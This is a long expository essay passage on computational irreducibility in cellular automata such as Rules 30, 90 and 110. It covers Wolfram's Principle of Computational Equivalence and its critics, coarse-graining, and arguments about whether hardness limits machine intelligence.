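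The argument is weaker for Rule 110, which may need around t³ steps to simulate t steps of a Turing machine. The argument therefore rules out only a general method of predicting T steps of Rule 110 with much less work than the cube root of T. This excludes anything like the shortcut for Rule 90, which takes work that grows only with the number of digits in T. But it doesn't rule out a method that takes work proportional to T, which would still be a great improvement on running the rule directly.

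This argument depends on Neary and Woods's efficient translation. Under the older translation, t steps of a Turing machine could take 2ᵗ steps of Rule 110, a number with about t binary digits. A shortcut whose running time grew with the number of digits would then have taken about t steps, no fewer than the original machine, so Rule 110 might have had a shortcut as good as Rule 90's without contradicting any theorem.

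Neary and Woods also proved in 2006 that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, which limits what people could gain by using many processors. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NC is the class of problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in a number of rounds that grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the size. Predicting Rule 90 is in NC, since each processor could apply the binary-digit test to a different cell. A problem is P-complete if it is in P and every other problem in P can be translated into it with little computation. So if a team of processors could reach step T of Rule 110 in about log² T rounds, similar teams could achieve the same kind of speedup for every problem in P, and P would equal NC. Most computer scientists doubt that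 the two are equal, but nobody has proved it. The result still allows smaller gains. A team with one processor per cell can already reach step T in T rounds, and a method that took √T rounds would not make P equal to NC.

Both results are about methods that have to work for every starting row. They imply that any drastic shortcut must fail for some rows, but a typical random row might still be easy to predict. They also don't cover a start from a single black cell, because the known way to compute with Rule 110 needs an elaborate pattern on both sides. Neither result applies to Rule 30, because nobody has proved that it is universal.

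### How much time people have actually saved

In 1984 Bill Gosper published a way of running the Game of Life that programmers now call Hashlife. In a single step of Life, a cell is affected only by itself and its immediate neighbours, so an 8 by 8 block determines its central 4 by 4 square two steps later. Hashlife computes that square once for each different block it meets and stores the result. It then combines stored results to find the centre of a 16 by 16 block four steps later, and keeps doubling the size of the block and the length of the jump. If a pattern keeps producing the same blocks, the program has already stored most of the answers and can jump ahead by an enormous number of steps. Many runs of a universal automaton such as Life can therefore have very large shortcuts. But Hashlife does badly on chaotic patterns, as Natal and Al-saadi (2025) note in *Fast Simulation of Cellular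 Automata by Self-Composition*.

Rule 30 is a test case for savings that don't depend on repetition. A cell's value after two steps depends on five starting cells, so a table with 2⁵ = 32 entries can do both steps at once. A table for three steps needs 2⁷ = 128 entries, and a table for k steps needs 2 to the power 2k + 1. Beyond a certain size, a table takes more time to build than it saves. The best choice of k grows in proportion to log n, which reduces the work of reaching step n from order n² to order n²/log n, but requires memory that grows like n²/(log n)³.

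For a billion steps, log n is about 30 in base 2. Even ignoring overheads, a saving of this size is tiny compared with the shortcut for Rule 150. The method is slower than ordinary programs that pack many cells into each word of memory and update them together. Natal and Al-saadi estimate that it would overtake such a program after about 60 years, using a 27-step table that fills 4.5 petabytes.

Wolfram would presumably call this speedup superficial, but it could matter a great deal for Zwirn's definition, which ignores constant factors but not a factor of log n. Natal and Al-saadi count each memory lookup as a single step, but a Turing machine can't jump around its tape, so the speedup may not carry over to Turing machines. If it did, Rule 30's sequence of rows could not be irreducible in Zwirn's sense, because writing out all the earlier rows takes on the order of n² steps. The same would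 be true of every other one-dimensional automaton whose rows keep getting wider. Whether an automaton is irreducible under an exact definition can therefore depend on a speedup too small to help with prediction.

### The Rule 30 prizes

In October 2019 Wolfram offered $10,000 for the answer to each of three questions about Rule 30's centre column, starting from a single black cell:

1. Does the column go on forever without settling into a repeating cycle?
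2. Do black and white cells occur equally often in the long run?
3. Does finding the nth cell take at least on the order of n steps of computation?

*Rule 30: One Black Cell* (2026), a web page by an independent group working on the first question, listed all three as open in October 2026.

The first question has seen the most progress. Jen's theorem that two columns cannot both end up repeating has a short proof when the columns are next to each other. Rule 30's formula, new = left XOR (centre OR right), can be rearranged as left = new XOR (centre OR right), so two neighbouring columns determine every column to their left. Suppose both columns repeat every p steps from step s onwards. Then every column further left also repeats every p steps from step s. But the pattern spreads left by only one cell per step, so a column far enough away stays white for more than p steps after step s and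 then turns black. A column that repeats every p steps cannot do this.

Nobody can start this chain from the centre column alone. Condrey found another way to handle the simplest case, in which the column settles on one colour. If the black cells in a starting row all lie within w cells of the centre, the centre cell keeps its first colour for at most w + 2 rows, including the starting row. The next case, in which the column repeats every two steps, is still open.

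Wolfram's billion computed cells show no cycle, but they can't rule one out. In another automaton he describes, with four colours, the centre column looks random for 251 steps and then keeps a single colour for at least a million. In Rule 30, the regular stripes on the left side of the pattern give way to disorder along a ragged boundary. Over the first 100,000 steps, this boundary moved away from the centre by about a quarter of a cell per step on average. Wolfram sees no sign that it will move back across the centre column, but he knows of no proof that it won't.

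The second question resembles an old one about π. People have computed more than 100 trillion binary digits of π, and 1s and 0s turn up almost equally often, but no one has proved that this continues forever.

The third question is the one about irreducibility, and it sets a fairly low bar. Even if the answer is yes, there could be a method that takes only about n steps, compared with n² for running the automaton directly. According to *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026), any substantial improvement on n² would be of interest. Skipping the earlier stages of a computation does not necessarily save much time. In 1995 Simon Plouffe discovered how to compute the nth binary digit of π without computing the earlier ones, but Wolfram points out that this still takes at least on the order of n operations.

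Some parts of Rule 30's pattern do have shortcuts. Nersissian (2026), in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135*, gives a formula for the eighth cell from the right-hand edge. At step n, this cell is black exactly when an odd number of the three binomial coefficients C(n + 10, 14), C(n + 1, 9) and C(n, 16) are odd. As with Rule 90, we can check whether each coefficient is odd from the binary digits of its two numbers. The result repeats every 32 steps. One billion is a multiple of 32, so the eighth cell is white at step one billion, as it is at step 0.

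This doesn't help much with the centre column. Cells further from the edge take longer to repeat. The 54th cell from the edge repeats only every 4,194,304 steps, and Nersissian proved that these periods grow without limit. The centre cell is one place further from the edge at each step, so every new centre cell would need a new formula. Finding the formulas also takes work, and nobody has shown that it takes less work than running the rule, or proved that some minimum amount of work is unavoidable.

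### Chaos, undecidability, incompressibility and NP-hardness

Wolfram's 1985 paper discusses several other kinds of difficulty alongside irreducibility, and they are easy to confuse with it.

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow into large ones, as they do in Rule 90. If we flip one cell in the starting row, the difference between the old run and the new one is itself a Rule 90 pattern grown from a single black cell, and it spreads by one cell in each direction at every step. A forecaster who gets one starting cell wrong will eventually make mistakes far away from it. But a forecaster who knows a finite starting row exactly can work out any later cell by using the binary-digit test for each black cell in that row and combining the results with XOR. Chaos makes prediction hard when information is missing, whereas Wolfram's point is that irreducible systems stay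 laborious to predict even with complete information.

Even when a question is decidable, there may be no shortcut to its answer. Undecidability, as in the halting problem, is a limit that remains even with unlimited time. A ring of n cells, in which the last cell is next to the first, doesn't have this limit. It has only 2ⁿ possible states, so under any fixed rule it must eventually repeat itself, and running it long enough will answer every question about its future. Starting from a single black cell on a small ring, Rule 30 repeats after about 2 to the power 0.63n steps, by Wolfram's estimate. If that trend continues, a ring of 100 cells would take around 10¹⁹ steps to repeat.

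Incompressibility measures how long a description must be, not how much work it takes to compute a result. A list of coin flips is incompressible, but anyone can look up an entry. Zwirn and Delahaye considered defining irreducible automata as those whose rows require longer and longer descriptions, but gave up the idea because of an automaton that adds a black cell at each end of a black block. Describing its nth row means specifying n, which takes more digits as n grows, but anyone can write the row down at once. They also considered logical depth, Charles Bennett's measure of how long an object's shortest program takes to produce it. This fails for functions that only output 0 or 1, because a very short program can print either value immediately, even if the function is irreducible.

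NP-hardness usually arises in searches, where checking a proposed answer is easy but finding one may mean trying an exponential number of possibilities. Running an automaton backwards can require such a search, for example to decide whether any earlier row produces a given stretch of K cells after K steps. Condrey cites a 1987 proof by Green that this problem is NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem of this type, even for a rule that depends only on nearest neighbours. Running such a rule forwards for T steps from a short starting row takes only about T² updates. That is polynomial in T, so forward prediction can't be NP-hard in this sense unless every NP problem has a polynomial-time solution. An irreducible automaton could still take only a few seconds to run for a thousand steps.

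## Are most complex-looking systems equally powerful?

Wolfram expects Rule 30 to be both universal and irreducible because of a more general claim, the Principle of Computational Equivalence. It holds that almost all processes that are "not obviously simple" are equally sophisticated computations. Wolfram calls this a "bold hypothesis" in *The Principle of Computational Equivalence* and applies it to every process, natural or artificial. A growing Rule 30 pattern, a thunderstorm and a train of thought all count as computations because each turns earlier states into later ones.

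The principle leads to irreducibility in four steps:

1. Almost all systems whose behaviour does not look simple are universal.
2. Universal systems all have the same computing power.
3. Brains, computers and measuring instruments are such systems, and no physical system has more power than they do.
4. So an observer cannot, in general, work out what a complex-looking system will do before the system does it.

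The upper limit on computing power is an old idea. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which says that a Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step calculation. Some critics have called Wolfram's principle a renaming of this thesis. *Book Review* (2002), by Scott Aaronson, then a computer scientist at Berkeley, identifies two additions, that universality is common in nature and that it arises without anyone engineering it. Even so, Aaronson thought the principle expressed the "conventional wisdom" of the field.

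### The evidence from small programs

Wolfram's main evidence comes from running every small program of a given type. In cellular automata, Turing machines and several other kinds of system, he found that some very simple rules produce complicated behaviour, and that making the rules more complicated added little to the complexity of the behaviour.

These surveys show that complicated-looking behaviour is common, but a picture can't show that a system is universal. In 2002 Wolfram could list only four of the 256 elementary rules as proved universal. They were Rule 110 and the versions of it with left and right swapped, black and white swapped, or both. If rules that differ only by these swaps are counted as one, the four are a single rule out of 88. He had a "strong suspicion" that many more would follow. The Turing machine with 2 states and 3 symbols supports his suspicion, because he proposed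 it as a candidate years before Smith's proof, although the proof needs a generous definition of universality.

Wolfram writes that a systematic search for proofs would show that some systems are universal and others are not, but would very often reach no conclusion. His principle implies that almost all the unsettled systems are universal. The principle is hard to test because a failure to find a proof never counts against it. A proof that Rule 30 is not universal would count against it, unless Wolfram's defenders then reclassified Rule 30 as simple.

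From a random row, Rule 90 produces disorder much like Rule 30's, but it can't work as a computer. Flipping one starting cell changes the same later cells whatever the rest of the row contains, so no signal can switch another on or off, as logic gates require. Wolfram can reply that Rule 90 produces a nested pattern from a single black cell, and that he counts nested patterns as obviously simple. But some other rule might have a simple structure that doesn't show in any picture.

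Wolfram also makes a stronger claim, that complex-looking behaviour is equally sophisticated even when the starting state is simple. Universality doesn't imply this, because it allows someone to choose the starting row. Wolfram suspects, without proof, that essentially every possible computation occurs somewhere in Rule 30's pattern, though finding a particular one may be impractical. Looking back at the book fifteen years later, he wrote that the whole principle "might not be true", and that Rule 30 might be doing something fundamentally simpler than what the air in a hurricane does.

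### Systems between simple and universal

Logicians have known since the 1950s that some systems are neither predictable nor universal. Their examples involve yes-or-no questions for which a program can eventually confirm every "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no". The halting problem is the hardest question of this type, because anyone who could look up its answers could settle all the others. Decidable questions, which a program can always answer, are the easiest. In 1944 Emil Post asked whether any questions lie between the two.

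Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently showed that some problems are harder than any decidable problem but easier than the halting problem. Their method produces two lists of numbers, A and B, and no program can work out what is on one list even if it can look up anything on the other. A can't be decidable, because a program could then work it out without looking anything up in B. It also can't be as hard as the halting problem, because a program could then work out B by looking things up in A. The same argument shows that B is intermediate too.

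We have to build the lists A and B so that each of infinitely many programs fails. To defeat a program that tries to work out A by looking things up in B, we pick a number, leave it off A and run the program for longer and longer. If it ever outputs that the number is not on A, we add the number to A and stop changing the part of B that the program looked at, so its answer stays wrong. But defeating another program may require a change to that part of B, so Friedberg and Muchnik ranked the programs. Work on a higher-ranked program is allowed to undo work on a lower-ranked one, and we then start again on the lower one with a new number. Each program has only finitely many above it, so we restart work on it only finitely often, and in the end every program fails.

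Gerald Sacks later proved that there is always another level of difficulty between any two. *Computational Processes and Incompleteness* (Sutner, 2009) describes how, for every level, there is a one-dimensional cellular automaton for which the question "does this row ever lead to that one?" has exactly that difficulty. For the same automaton, the question of whether two rows ever lead to the same row can have a different difficulty, so an automaton's "sophistication" may depend on what you ask about it.

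Wolfram's principle applies to "almost all" complex-looking systems, so a few exceptions don't refute it. In *Intermediate degrees*, Wolfram also argues that these are exceptions only if we look at the output alone. The machinery that produces the lists runs every possible program, so it contains universal components.

Sutner made this reply testable. He defined a process as a starting row plus a rule simple enough for a machine with a fixed amount of memory to apply in one pass. An observer, also with fixed memory, reads each row and copies out selected parts. Sutner calls the process complete if some observer's record is as hard as the halting problem, and intermediate if some record is undecidable but none is that hard. The observer has to be weak because a stronger one could do the computing itself, and then even a row of zeros that only grows longer would seem complete.

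Under this definition, a simplified version of the Friedberg–Muchnik construction is complete. It builds an intermediate list with the help of a second list, and an observer who records both has enough information to solve the halting problem. Sutner conjectures that the same is true of all such constructions. He leaves open whether Antonín Kučera's method, which is different, could produce an intermediate process.

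Intermediate problems also seem to arise only when logicians construct them. Sutner quotes the logician Martin Davis, who wrote in 2003 that nobody had found one among problems already studied for other reasons. In *Mathematical results related to the heuristic Principle of Computational Equivalence*, Spector (2020) was still asking other logicians whether they knew of a natural example.

Intermediate systems are a weak objection to the principle, because a natural system that is undecidable is probably as hard as the halting problem. But this doesn't show that Rule 30 is that hard, since nobody has shown that any question about its pattern is undecidable. A stronger objection to Wolfram's claim is that many complex-looking systems may be far less powerful than universal ones.

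### What equal power leaves out

Universal systems can compute the same things if they have unlimited time and memory. MathWorld's *Principle of Computational Equivalence* concludes that computation is "simply a question of translating inputs and outputs" from one system to another. In practice, a universal system can still be useless if the translation is too complicated or the computation takes too long.

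Suppose a Turing machine running a billion steps per second needs a million steps for some task. It finishes in a thousandth of a second. Rule 110 is universal under either time limit, but at the same speed, and ignoring constant factors, it would need over 600 years under the published limit of t³ log t steps, or less than six hours under the improved one.

Aaronson's review argues that because tiny universal machines need complicated encodings, the search for a clever program has become a search for a clever encoding. He asks whether an extremely short program can solve a useful problem, such as multiplying matrices, with the input written in the standard way, and says Wolfram never comes close to giving an example. He also points out the exponential slowdown that Neary and Woods later removed.

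Quantum computers would make the differences in speed between equally powerful systems even larger. They can compute only what a Turing machine can, but in theory they can factor large numbers exponentially faster than ordinary computers using the best published methods. In 2002 Wolfram suspected that this advantage came from idealised models and would not hold in reality.

### Are brains universal?

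The claim that observers can't outrun complex systems requires only that brains be no more powerful than a universal computer. Wolfram argues that they can't be more powerful, because any computation that gives actual results must be a physical process and is therefore subject to the limits on physical processes in general. This is plausible but not certain.

For weather and brains to be equally powerful, brains must also reach that limit. Wolfram's own writing gives reason to doubt that they do. In 2002 he conceded that the rules found in nature might not be typical, since engineers choose rules whose behaviour they can predict and natural selection seems to do something similar. Brains are products of natural selection. He nonetheless suspected at the time that human thinking was irreducible, as he explains in his discussion of free will.

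Wolfram rates thinking lower in his recent essays. In *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (2023), he says that brains seem to specialise in "fundamentally shallow computations" and that people need computers for deeper ones. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), he describes what brains do as "distinctly weaker" than general computation. He thinks the activity of individual neurons may well be irreducible, but conscious thought captures only a small part of it, and working memory holds only about five to seven items. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can still follow the table of any Turing machine, so people are universal in that sense, although very slow.

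This revision makes it harder to treat weather and minds as equally powerful. It doesn't weaken the argument that people can't predict complex systems faster than the systems run, since weaker observers would be even less able to do so.

### Ways to outrun a universal system

Equal computing power doesn't stop one system from predicting another. Suppose two identical laptops each sort the same million names. One compares every name with every other, which takes about 500 billion comparisons. The other sorts small groups and merges them, which takes about 20 million. The second laptop finishes long before the first, so it has predicted the first laptop's result with a large shortcut. Irreducibility therefore requires, beyond equivalence, that the system does not work wastefully. Hashlife exploits this kind of waste in many Game of Life patterns.

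An observer can also predict a system without a shortcut, by computing the same steps faster. Suppose someone builds Rule 30 out of lamps that change once a second. The lamps take nearly three hours to reach step 10,000. A laptop can do the about 100 million cell updates required in under a second. If Rule 30 is irreducible, the laptop has saved no work, but it still produces the answer hours early.

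So the last step of Wolfram's argument is too strong as a claim about time, but it can support the claim that a cleverer method won't greatly reduce the computation needed to predict an irreducible system. This matters most when the observer is much smaller than the system. No computer could track every molecule of the atmosphere, let alone do so faster than the air moves. Yet, as Wolfram acknowledges, weather forecasts have had some success several days ahead since the 1970s. They can succeed because forecasters don't need every detail. Wolfram thinks the remaining difficulty is probably due more to irreducibility than to chaos.

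### The reviews of Wolfram's book

Many reviewers of *A New Kind of Science* objected to its tone and its treatment of earlier work. Aaronson noted that the book has 349 pages of endnotes but no bibliography, and that Wolfram usually mentions earlier research only to dismiss it. The physicist Leo Kadanoff wrote in *Physics Today* in 2002 that he found no new kind of science in it. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, complained that Wolfram had ignored existing research on classifying complexity. Wolfram anticipated some of this criticism in an endnote, where he says a more modest style would have made the book much less clear. These complaints affect how much credit he deserves, but a principle can be true even if other people thought of most of it first.

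In a 2003 article in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, the mathematician Lawrence Gray called the principle vague and said that it made no directly verifiable predictions. He also accused Wolfram of confusing different kinds of universality. Sutner's definition partly addresses the criticism that the principle is vague, but Wolfram didn't propose that definition, and it covers only undecidability, which puts no limit on computing time.

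Aaronson also tested a supposed consequence of the principle, Wolfram's suggestion that even simple cases of NP-complete problems would usually be as hard as any. He considered the problem of running Rule 110 backwards, which asks whether a suitable starting row of n cells leads to a given final row in t steps. There are 2ⁿ possible starting rows, and each leads to exactly one final row, so a final row has one starting row on average. A program can therefore usually work backwards, keeping a short list of candidates, and check them all. Some versions of this problem may be very hard for carefully chosen final rows, but almost all randomly chosen ones are easy, even though Rule 110 is universal.

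Aaronson also doubted that anyone could learn much from Wolfram's method of analysing every small program, since even Turing machines with five states and two symbols seemed out of reach. Nobody then knew the maximum number of steps such a machine could run on a blank tape before halting. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that the maximum is 47,176,870, the record Aaronson had cited. Wolfram's method therefore goes a little further than Aaronson expected, although the number of machines still grows very quickly as states are added.

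Aaronson's other main criticism was of Wolfram's physics. Wolfram proposed that space is a network that changes by deterministic rules, with long threads connecting entangled particles. He thought such a theory, if fundamental, could make the upper limit on computing power certain. Aaronson argued that no such model could match both relativity and the correlations that quantum mechanics predicts between distant measurements. Todd Rowland, an employee of Wolfram's, replied that a single update of the network might include both measurements. Aaronson answered that only observers moving in particular ways would see this update as one event, whereas in relativity no observer's motion is special. If Aaronson is right, Wolfram loses one argument for the upper limit, but the limit still holds because ordinary computers can simulate quantum mechanics, even if slowly.

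Shalizi also objected that cellular automata are too simple to account for the complexity of things that have evolved. This is wrong about what simple rules can do, since Rule 110 can simulate evolution, but it has more force against the idea that simple rules produce such things on their own. Wolfram now gives selection a larger role. *Endless Forms Most Beautiful and Most Wonderful* (Wolfram, 2026) treats irreducible behaviour as "raw material" on which adaptive evolution acts. He presents this as an abstract framework, not a model of any particular organism, so it doesn't answer the physicist Steven Weinberg's objection that Wolfram's methods had not satisfactorily explained any real-world system.

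### Weather, brains and goals

In *Intelligence in the Universe*, Wolfram notes that people usually connect intelligence with the ability to do sophisticated computations. If intelligence is that ability, and sophisticated computation is everywhere, then intelligence should be everywhere too. On this view, the saying that the weather has a mind of its own is close to the truth.

Wolfram's *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology* illustrates this with a spacecraft that finds swirling patterns on another planet. The spacecraft sends a probe, the patterns change, and it sends another probe in response. Later it exchanges radio signals with Earth. Both exchanges are physical processes, and Wolfram's principle implies that the computations involved are equally sophisticated. He therefore calls the swirling patterns an "alien intelligence", though he grants there is no obvious way to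 attribute purposes to something like the weather.

If intelligence is the ability to solve problems and reach goals, an account of it can't leave out purposes. Suppose one chess program searches for good positions, and another picks legal moves according to the colours of cells in Rule 30. The second may do as much computing as the first, and its computation may be irreducible, but it will lose nearly every game. Both programs can run on the same laptop. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and writer, made the general point in his review of Wolfram's book that computers of equal power can run programs of very unequal ability.

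We can test whether a system has a goal by disturbing it and seeing whether it still reaches the same result by another route. Someone walking to a shop will go around a closed road, while a storm that meets a mountain range ends up somewhere else. A defender of Wolfram could say that we recognise goals only when they resemble our own, and that a storm might have goals we can't identify, but this test doesn't depend on that resemblance. The test isn't perfect, since a ball in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push. General intelligence requires far more than one such success, and nobody has shown that weather has anything like it.

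Wolfram's recent writing moves part of the way towards this view. In Edge's *AI & The Future Of Civilization*, he says that people differ from other systems because of their particular history, which gives them purposes and goals. His 2023 essay on AI and jobs applies the idea to ChatGPT. An untrained neural network with the same structure also computes, but it produces text that means nothing to people, because it hasn't been trained on billions of pages of human writing. So by Wolfram's own account, the system is useful because of specific information that the principle doesn't take into account.

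We also can't infer much from the principle about how far one mind can surpass another. In *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, Wolfram (2016) said that it made "superintelligence" less plausible, because intelligence exists in many things and is broadly equivalent across them. In his 2025 essay, he writes that there would not be much to say about bigger brains if the subject were "computation in general", but he discusses them at length because brains have the narrower job of turning large amounts of sensory information into decisions. A human brain supports language with grammar, which a cat's brain doesn't seem to do, and Wolfram thinks that much larger brains might use many more concepts and model the world more precisely. Such differences can greatly affect which goals a mind can reach, even if cats, people and storms are all equivalent in Wolfram's sense.

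## Prediction without full simulation

Even if no shortcut predicts the complete state of a system, one may predict the part that matters. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know if it will rain, not where each drop will fall. Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for such partial predictions in cellular automata by coarse-graining. They replaced blocks of cells with summary values and looked for a rule that governs the summaries.

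### How coarse-graining works

To coarse-grain an automaton, we divide its row into blocks of N cells. We then choose a table that turns each possible block into one coarse cell, and look for a new rule that can update the coarse cells without any other information. One step of the new rule must correspond to N steps of the old one.

We can get a summary of the row after N steps either by running the original automaton for N steps and then summarising, or by summarising the starting row and then running the new rule once. Israeli and Goldenfeld accept a new rule only if the two results agree exactly for every possible starting row. The results then also agree after 2N steps, 3N steps and so on, so anyone who wants only the summary can ignore the original cells.

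Under Rule 128, a cell becomes black only if it and both its neighbours were black, so a run of black cells loses one cell from each end at every step. Suppose we divide the row into pairs and call a pair black only if both its cells are black. For a pair to be black two steps from now, it must be black already, and so must the two cells on each side of it. These six cells make up three whole pairs, so over two steps, a pair becomes black only if it and both neighbouring pairs were black, which is Rule 128 again.

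```
         original cells          summary
step 0   00 01 11 11 11 11 00    0 0 1 1 1 1 0
step 1   00 00 11 11 11 10 00
step 2   00 00 01 11 11 00 00    0 0 0 1 1 0 0
```

Applying Rule 128 once to the upper summary gives the lower one.

Most ways of summarising fail this test. Suppose we had called a pair black if at least one of its cells was black. The rows 11 11 11 and 01 01 01 would then have the same summary, three black pairs. But after two steps the middle pair is 11 in the first row and 00 in the second, so no rule that uses only the summary can predict both correctly.

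Rule 184, a simple model of traffic on a one-lane road, shows why someone might want a summary. Each black cell is a car that moves one place to the right if the next cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld counted the cars in each pair of cells and found an exact rule for how the counts change. The coarse version shows where the road is empty and where there are jams, but not which cell the car is in when a pair holds only one.

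### What the summaries leave out

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The 16 failures were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirrored or colour-swapped versions. The search may have been too small. There are 65,534 ways to summarise blocks of four cells as black or white, excluding the two that make every block the same colour, and over four billion ways for blocks of five. They suspect that more computing power would have let them coarse-grain the remaining rules too.

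Some summaries discard information that affects the future. Rule 146 is a class 3 rule and looks random. If we divide its row into blocks of three cells and call a block black when all three cells are black and white otherwise, the blocks follow Rule 128. Swapping one white block for a different white block can change the detailed pattern, and the differences can keep spreading forever, but the summary stays the same. The summary lets us perfectly predict the shrinking of large black regions, but nothing else.

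Other summaries merge only blocks whose differences soon disappear, so they keep all of the long-term behaviour but save less. In Rule 110, merging equivalent blocks removes 1,131 of the 4,096 possible blocks of 12 cells.

Israeli and Goldenfeld reduced Rule 110, which is universal, to a predictable rule, but its predictions, though always correct, tell us almost nothing. Some five-cell patterns can appear only in the starting row because Rule 110 never produces them. If we summarise each five-cell block as a single cell, coloured black for one such pattern and white for any other, the summary is entirely white after one step and stays white.

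Israeli and Goldenfeld had more success with a 14-colour universal automaton designed by Albert and Culik. Part of its rule table had been left open, so they filled the gaps by leaving the cell unchanged in those cases. They then found a four-colour summary in which the coarse cells never change. It shows three types of lasting structure and leaves out everything else. An observer can therefore know where those structures will be at any later time, even though some questions about the automaton are undecidable.

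Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that irreducibility is a poor measure of complexity for physics, because physicists usually want only large-scale information. Their count of 240 rules makes their case look stronger than it is, because it includes Rule 110. An observer also can't choose freely what to predict, because each rule allows only certain summaries. But Israeli and Goldenfeld's test is much stricter than practical forecasting requires, since a forecaster can accept small errors and ignore starting states that never occur.

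### Pockets of reducibility

In his 2002 book, Wolfram concluded that scientists will never find an "easy theory" for most behaviour that looks complex. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, he argues that science can still succeed because every irreducible system also has infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", or aspects of its behaviour that are predictable with limited effort. Scientists mostly study these pockets. If Rule 146 is irreducible, its coarse version would be one of them.

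Infinitely many pockets of reducibility may still be of little use. Rule 30 has infinitely many repeating diagonals near its right-hand edge, each with its own shortcut, but none of these shortcuts helps much in predicting the centre column. An intelligent system needs pockets that contain the facts its goals depend on, and Wolfram's argument does not guarantee that such pockets exist.

People can improve their chances of predicting what will happen by choosing which systems to depend on. Wolfram points out that much of technology relies on computationally reducible phenomena. But he adds that we often have to answer questions about nature that we didn't choose, and we can't always replace them with easier ones.

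### Do people need models to cope?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith turned the difficulty of prediction into an argument against machine intelligence in a 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, sets out their main argument roughly as follows:

1. There are complex systems that no computer can model well enough to make reliable predictions.
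2. People cope with the world.
3. If brains are computers, people can cope only if they have reliable models of some of these systems in their surroundings.
4. So brains are not computers.

Landgrebe and Smith believe people manage through "coupling", a continuous physical interaction with their surroundings. They think no computer can model these interactions well enough to reproduce them, and conclude that machines can't match human intelligence.

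Simon accepts the first premise for the sake of argument but objects that "cope" can mean two things. If it means doing as well as someone who had reliable models, people don't cope, because floods and financial crises regularly take them by surprise. If it means something less demanding, the third premise is false, because a computer could also cope in that sense without reliable models.

We can check this with Rule 30. Suppose an operator wants one cell to flash a message in Morse code. The operator can see that cell and its right neighbour, and can set the colour of its left neighbour before each step. The cell's next colour will be left XOR (centre OR right), so the operator sets the left neighbour to

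left = wanted colour XOR (centre OR right)

and the cell takes the wanted colour every time. The rest of the row may be as irreducible as Wolfram believes, but the operator needs no model of it and never looks more than one step ahead.

Control gets harder when there is a delay. Suppose the operator can set only the cell 1,000 places to the left of the target, so each choice takes 1,000 steps to affect it. Perfect control is still possible, because flipping the distant cell always flips the target's colour 1,000 steps later. But the operator must know the colours of 2,000 other cells and work out their effect, which takes about a million cell updates for each choice. How much of a model someone needs depends on how quickly their actions take effect and how often they can correct mistakes. Cyclists can correct their balance from moment to moment, while farmers choosing a crop in spring have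 to guess what the summer will be like.

The operator's method is a kind of coupling, so Landgrebe and Smith are right that coupling can replace prediction. But a one-line program can carry out the same method. Philosophers who stress coupling often cite the Watt governor, a spinning device that keeps an engine at a steady speed without predicting anything. A computer with a speed sensor can do that job too. To distinguish people from machines, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that human coupling involves something no program connected to sensors and motors could do.

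Landgrebe and Smith's second argument is that brains are not computers because nobody can model a brain reliably, and so nobody can emulate one accurately enough in a computer. Simon replies that this confuses copying a type of thing with copying one particular example of it. A weather simulation run a month ahead can produce realistic storms, though not the ones that will actually arrive. In the same way, an emulation might think as a human brain does without matching the next thought of any particular person. If Landgrebe and Smith mean an exact match, failure wouldn't show that brains aren't computers, because a laptop that takes random numbers from electrical noise is a computer even though nobody can predict its every action.

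### Hard problems with good enough answers

Other critics of powerful AI argue from computational hardness. The writer Ramez Naam argues that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, a designer twice as capable can build something only about 1.4 times as good, and progress soon slows.

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern reconstructs the general argument as follows. Most tasks an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or worse, so even the best agent can solve only small cases. A better agent solves slightly larger cases for slightly greater rewards, which make little difference in the long run. Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises, but thinks every premise is doubtful or false.

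The first premise is mistaken because it treats the worst case as the usual one. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities, and the known methods take exponential time in the worst cases. Researchers have nonetheless found the shortest tour for a case with 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length, a negligible difference for practical uses such as planning deliveries.

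An agent can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that struggles to recognise its surroundings can follow barcodes on the floor. An attacker who can't break a code mathematically may be able to steal the key. Gwern quotes a paraphrase of von Neumann, "All processes that are unstable we shall control", which describes the operator's approach to Rule 30.

Hardness results also describe only how the work grows with the size of the problem, without accounting for constant factors or the amount of hardware, so two agents can face the same growth while one is a million times faster. Naam's calculation assumes a fixed amount of computing power, but a capable system could help obtain more. Aaronson says, in a passage Gwern quotes, that machines would only need better rules of thumb to outdo people, not fast solutions to every NP problem.

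Gwern argues convincingly against the claim that computational hardness makes all minds roughly equal, but the argument has less force against irreducibility. If Wolfram is right that typical runs of Rule 30 have no shortcut, looking at average cases instead of the worst ones doesn't help. Approximation and control can still help, as the coarse version of Rule 146 and the Morse code operator show, and so can faster hardware.

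### AI, science and the Riemann hypothesis

In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram says firmly that AI won't eventually answer every scientific question. An AI's predictions are computations too, and by his Principle of Computational Equivalence they are no more sophisticated than the processes they predict. He concludes that an AI can't systematically predict an irreducible process without working through its steps. When he trained a neural network to continue an automaton's pattern, it predicted the simple parts well but the complicated parts only roughly.

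If Wolfram is right, computational irreducibility limits people and machines equally. He also expects AI to help find new pockets of reducibility. An AI could therefore outdo every human scientist without ever finding a shortcut through an irreducible process. How far it can go depends on how many open questions have answers that people have merely failed to find.

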